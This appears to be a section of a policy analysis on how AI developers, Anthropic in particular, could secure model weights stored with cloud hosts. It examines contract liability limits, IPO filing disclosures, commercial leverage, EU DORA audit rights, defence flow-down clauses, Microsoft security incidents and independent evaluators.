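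AWS limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim. If a developer had paid $10 billion in that time for the machines from which the technician took its model, the limit would be $10 billion. But AWS separately excludes the value of the customer's content and any lost profits, revenue or customers, which are nearly everything a developer loses when someone steals a model. The developer might recover little more than the cost of investigating the theft.

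If the same terms applied to a copy on Bedrock, the limit could be close to zero, because it would be based on the developer's payments to AWS. A developer that sells through Bedrock receives money from AWS and may pay it very little for the service. A separate agreement with its own limit presumably governs these copies.

AWS accepts that its liability limits do not apply where the law forbids them, and many American courts refuse to let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing. If a senior executive ordered a theft, as in Habryka's scenario, the host might therefore face a much larger claim, including one under trade-secret law. The limits protect AWS best if it was only careless in supervising a dishonest technician, which is probably more likely.

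The other remedies also favour AWS. It can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer poses a security risk, but the customer has no matching right. Customers must pay "without setoff or counterclaim", so they cannot withhold payment to make AWS fix a problem. Either side can terminate if the other does not cure a material breach within 30 days. A customer can also leave for any reason by closing its account, but this may not release it from a separate promise to spend a minimum amount.

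### What is public about the negotiated contracts

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviews the filing's 33 exhibits. They include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, as well as a chip lease and two office leases, but Rijo lists no hosting contract with any of the three large clouds. Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements under a rule that lets companies withhold terms that are confidential and not material.

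Outsiders cannot even compile a reliable list of hosts from these documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. The two companies named each other in only four of these. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but only Akamai disclosed the relationship by name.

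Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036 or pay the difference, and that it cannot cancel unless Amazon commits a material breach. Lawyers generally call a breach material if it deprives the other side of much of what it bargained for.

It is debatable whether the technician's theft would meet that test. Amazon could argue that it was still supplying the computing power Anthropic had paid for. Anthropic could reply that it would never have rented the machines without secure storage for its models. They could also disagree about whether fixing the faulty control would cure the breach while the stolen copy is still in circulation.

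The two companies could settle these questions in advance by listing the security failures that count as material and cannot be cured. Such a clause would probably give Anthropic more leverage than any right to damages, because a serious lapse would put the rest of the $110 billion at risk. No such clause appears in the public accounts of the filing.

### Who depends on whom

Anthropic's filing described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The table combines that article's investment figures for Amazon and Google with the spending commitments in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). For Microsoft, the table gives the maximum investment the company announced in November 2025.

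| Host | Investment in Anthropic | Further investment, with conditions | Anthropic's minimum spending | Host's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | $110.0 billion | Nova |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion | $121.3 billion | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | None announced | $44.9 billion | MAI |

Reports of the filing differ on Amazon's investment. Mint puts it at $13 billion so far, with an option to invest $20 billion more. Anthropic's commitment to Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose within a week. Anthropic must pay all three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity.

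Less is public about OpenAI, which has filed only confidentially for its own stock market listing. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions. OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS.

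Owning shares does not by itself give the hosts control of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic partners mainly hold a class of stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon has no seat on the board. The hosts have more influence through money they have not yet paid. Amazon will provide a further $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity, and Google has tied its next $20 billion to performance targets. If Anthropic stopped using a host's machines over a security dispute, it could miss such a milestone and lose funding as well as capacity.

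Anthropic would also struggle to replace the machines. It told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the company also warned that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". A host could give its own models priority when new chips arrived, without openly threatening Anthropic.

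Moving is expensive even when another host has room. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, estimated in June that an emergency move away from SpaceX, another of Anthropic's suppliers, would cost $3–5 billion. Either company could then end the contract with 90 days' notice. Such a term lets a developer end the contract easily, but it also means the developer can lose its machines within three months. Anthropic has since signed further agreements with SpaceX, so the notice period and the cost may have changed.

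The hosts also have a lot to lose. Sales through the three clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. The hosts keep a share of these sales, which Reuters calculated at about 16 cents per dollar for Amazon and Google in 2025. Amazon also recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), and has built a data-centre campus, Rainier, for Anthropic's models. A theft that ruined Anthropic would hurt Amazon as both an investor and a host, and would alarm other companies that keep secrets on AWS.

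Anthropic has already promised the $276 billion in minimum spending, so that money gives it less leverage than a contract it has not yet signed, for which a host has more reason to make concessions. Anthropic expects to pay another $125–150 billion for chips from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It could ask for audit rights and a definition of material breach in any part of that spending still under negotiation.

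Using several hosts also helps. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, so no single host can cut off all of its computing power. But each additional host means more copies of the model to protect.

Anthropic also plans to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, it will lease computing capacity itself while other companies provide the land, electricity and data-centre operations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report. The strategy would weaken the motive for the corporate theft that worried Habryka, but the technician would still work for another company in a building that Anthropic does not run.

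### A worked example of withdrawal

The numbers in this example are assumptions, not estimates for any real company. A developer earns $60 billion a year, or $5 billion a month, and its revenue is proportional to its traffic. Host A serves 50% of the traffic. The developer discovers that an administrator at Host A can copy its weights alone, and Host A refuses to change this.

If the developer withdraws completely, its other hosts can absorb 15 percentage points of the traffic. The remaining 35% goes unserved, which costs the developer 35% of $5 billion a month, or $1.75 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized.

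Host A loses much less. If it sells all of this traffic through its own service and keeps 16 cents of each dollar, as in Reuters' calculation, it loses $400 million a month, its share of $2.5 billion. The developer loses about $1.47 billion, more than three times as much, even after saving the fees on its lost sales. Host A may also recover some of its loss, because customers who lose the developer's model may buy a competitor's from the same host. Bedrock customers who lost Claude, for example, could switch to OpenAI's models without leaving AWS.

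The developer may also have to keep paying for machines it no longer uses. Under a commitment like Anthropic's to Amazon, spread evenly over ten years, it would owe about $900 million a month. It could end that obligation only by showing that Host A had materially breached the contract.

A developer with large reserves could survive this for a while. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, though Anthropic has committed several times that amount to computing power. The developer could also move some machines from research to serving customers, since serving customers takes at most 27% of Anthropic's computing power. That would limit the lost sales but delay the next model, and it would work only if the machines were not at Host A. Customers who left might not return, so the monthly figure probably understates the damage from a long dispute.

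The developer would lose much less by taking gentler steps. If its newest model would account for 30% of Host A's traffic, it would account for 15% of the total.

| Step | Traffic that leaves Host A | Traffic unserved | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw all models | 50 points | 35 points | $1.75 billion a month |
| Suspend all models for one week | 50 points | 35 points | About $400 million in total |
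| Withhold the newest model, and every customer moves | 15 points | None | None |
| Withhold the newest model, and a third of its customers refuse to move | 15 points | 5 points | $250 million a month |
| Sign no new contracts with Host A | None | None | None at first |

The developer would lose little by withholding its newest model from Host A, because the other hosts have just enough capacity to run it. This would also protect the weights that are probably the most dangerous to lose. Host A would find this threat easier to believe than a threat to withdraw completely, since the developer could keep it up for months. However, the older models would stay on Host A's machines, and anyone who can copy their weights today could still do so. Withholding the newest model would also achieve little if the developer trained it on Host A's machines and left a copy there.

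Developers can switch off a model quickly when they have to. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes Jan Karstens, a software executive, who recalled that Anthropic was ordered in summer 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Anthropic would find it harder to do this without an order, because competitors are ready to take its customers and a contract might require it to supply every host.

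### How banks got audit rights

European banks once had much the same problem as AI developers, because they depended on a few larger cloud companies that were reluctant to negotiate. The European Union dealt with this through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

DORA works partly through banks' contracts with cloud companies. If a cloud service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". It must also cover incident assistance, reporting, termination and an orderly exit. Banks don't have to bargain for these terms, because a cloud company that refused them would lose the business of every bank in the EU that needed them.

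European supervisors can also oversee the most important providers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand documents from these companies and inspect their premises. A company that doesn't cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The supervisors' security recommendations are not binding, but as a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a provider that ignores them.

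An AI developer has no such law to rely on. It can ask for the same contract terms, but a host that refuses loses at most one customer. DORA may still help a little, because if a supervisor makes AWS improve physical security at a data centre, it also becomes harder for a technician to steal Claude's weights. But supervisors focus on risks to the financial system, so they have little reason to ask who can access the accounts that hold an AI company's weights.

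### Flow-down in American defence contracts

The US Department of Defense has long used flow-down clauses. Its standard clause on sensitive defence information requires contractors to protect the information, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve images of affected systems for 90 days. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the information. If they store the information with an outside cloud host, they must ensure that the host meets a government security baseline and follows the same reporting and preservation rules.

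Because these rules bar contractors from using ordinary cloud services for this information, large cloud companies now offer separate services built to government standards. In November 2025, the department also began phasing in a certification scheme that requires an outside assessment for many contracts where it used to accept the contractor's own claim of compliance.

In March 2025, MORSECORP, a defence contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had broken its cybersecurity obligations. Among other things, it had used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the company met the government's baseline. The contractor paid rather than the host, and a developer would be in the same position if it promised security that it had not obtained from its supplier.

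The department has two advantages that a developer lacks. It is such a large customer that its suppliers can hardly risk being excluded, and it can use the False Claims Act, under which a company that defrauds the government may owe three times the loss. The act also rewards whistleblowers, one of whom brought the MORSECORP case. A developer that suspects its host of lying has to pay for its own lawsuit, and the host holds most of the evidence.

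Developers can use some of this power when they sell to the government. If a defence agency wants to use Claude through a host, it can make the security of the weights a condition of the purchase. The host would then risk losing a government contract as well as harming its relationship with the developer. But the condition might cover only the copies that serve the government, so a thief could steal the weights from an ordinary data centre instead.

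### Two cases involving Microsoft

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including accounts of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private experts, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

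The board could not fine Microsoft or compel it to give evidence. It relied on Microsoft's cooperation and on publicity, reinforced by the federal government's importance as a customer. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility before Congress in June 2024. The company also expanded its security programme and linked part of its executives' pay to security. Before the report, it had already agreed under government pressure to give more customers detailed logs at no extra charge.

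The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for better logs and written its own alert. Many other victims could not have found it that way. A developer on Bedrock is in a weaker position than those victims because AWS does not advertise any way for it to buy access to the logs.

The board's report also shows how hard it can be to prove what went wrong. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. It published a likely explanation in September 2023 and corrected it only six months later, after repeated questions from the board. If a contract requires the developer to show which control failed, an unexplained theft could leave the developer without a remedy. A better clause would require the host to show that the agreed controls were working.

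A developer could not easily copy the board's method. It can publish a complaint about a host, but its contract may forbid it to reveal what it knows, and the host can dismiss the complaint as a commercial dispute. The developer can't count on the board either, because the US government removed its members in January 2025.

The second case, which was quicker, began in July 2025, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" supervised them but often lacked the skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Within days, Microsoft announced that it would stop using China-based engineers for this work. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he had ended the practice, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and required an outside audit at Microsoft's expense. The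 Pentagon later extended the ban to its other cloud vendors.

The Pentagon got its way because it could threaten a valuable relationship, and because few American companies would publicly defend giving engineers in China access to military systems. It did not have to move its data or win a lawsuit. A developer with a similar complaint about a host's staff would have less money to withhold and no comparable political support, although it could try to persuade the government to take up the matter.

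But the Pentagon could not use its power until it knew about the engineers. According to ProPublica, Microsoft's security plan for the department described escorted access but did not mention that some of the staff were in China. This suggests that a developer should ask exactly who can reach its weights, where they work and who employs them, and have someone independent check the answers.

### Whether outside evaluators could inspect hosts

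In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to do the same. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR does not list Amazon or Microsoft among the signatories.

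Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That access extends no further than Anthropic's own, so evaluators cannot enter an AWS data centre or open the logs on Bedrock, because Anthropic's employees cannot.

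An evaluator embedded in the developer could still ask to read the hosting contracts, check them for audit rights and notice periods, and ask the security team what evidence each host has provided. That would show what supported Clinton's 2025 assurance about Anthropic's deployment environments. The hosts' confidentiality clauses might prevent this, so a developer that takes the pledge seriously should negotiate an exception for evaluators.

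An evaluator would need the host's consent to inspect the host. The developer could obtain it through an audit right that extends to an auditor of the developer's choice, as DORA requires for banks. Alternatively, the host could make its own pledge. Google has signed the accord, but it did so as a developer promising to have its own safety practices assessed, so it could reasonably say that the promise does not cover its treatment of Claude. SpaceXAI, which also signed the accord and supplies computing power to Anthropic, is in the same position.

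Embedded evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The conflict would be worse for hosts. Accenture also owns Avanade, a joint venture with Microsoft, so it would be inspecting a business partner if it examined Azure.

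Non-profit evaluators such as METR have fewer conflicts of this kind, but they have limited money and staff, and they specialise in how models behave. Checking whether a technician can carry a disk out of a building, or whether an administrator can read a machine's memory, requires experts in physical and cloud security. The firms that already certify data centres are better suited to that work, if someone tells them the right things to check.

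CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the terms of the pledges are still unsettled, including how to fund evaluators, what access they will have and whom they will report to. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. The assessors that OpenAI has since appointed have no stated role at its hosts.

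A shared audit may be the most practical option. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models on Bedrock and Azure, and both want to know who can access the accounts. They could jointly appoint one security firm to examine each host, as European banks can do with a provider they share. The host would face one inspection instead of several, and would find it harder to refuse two of its most important suppliers together than either alone. Each developer would have to trust the firm not to reveal its arrangements to the other, and the host would still have to agree to the inspection.
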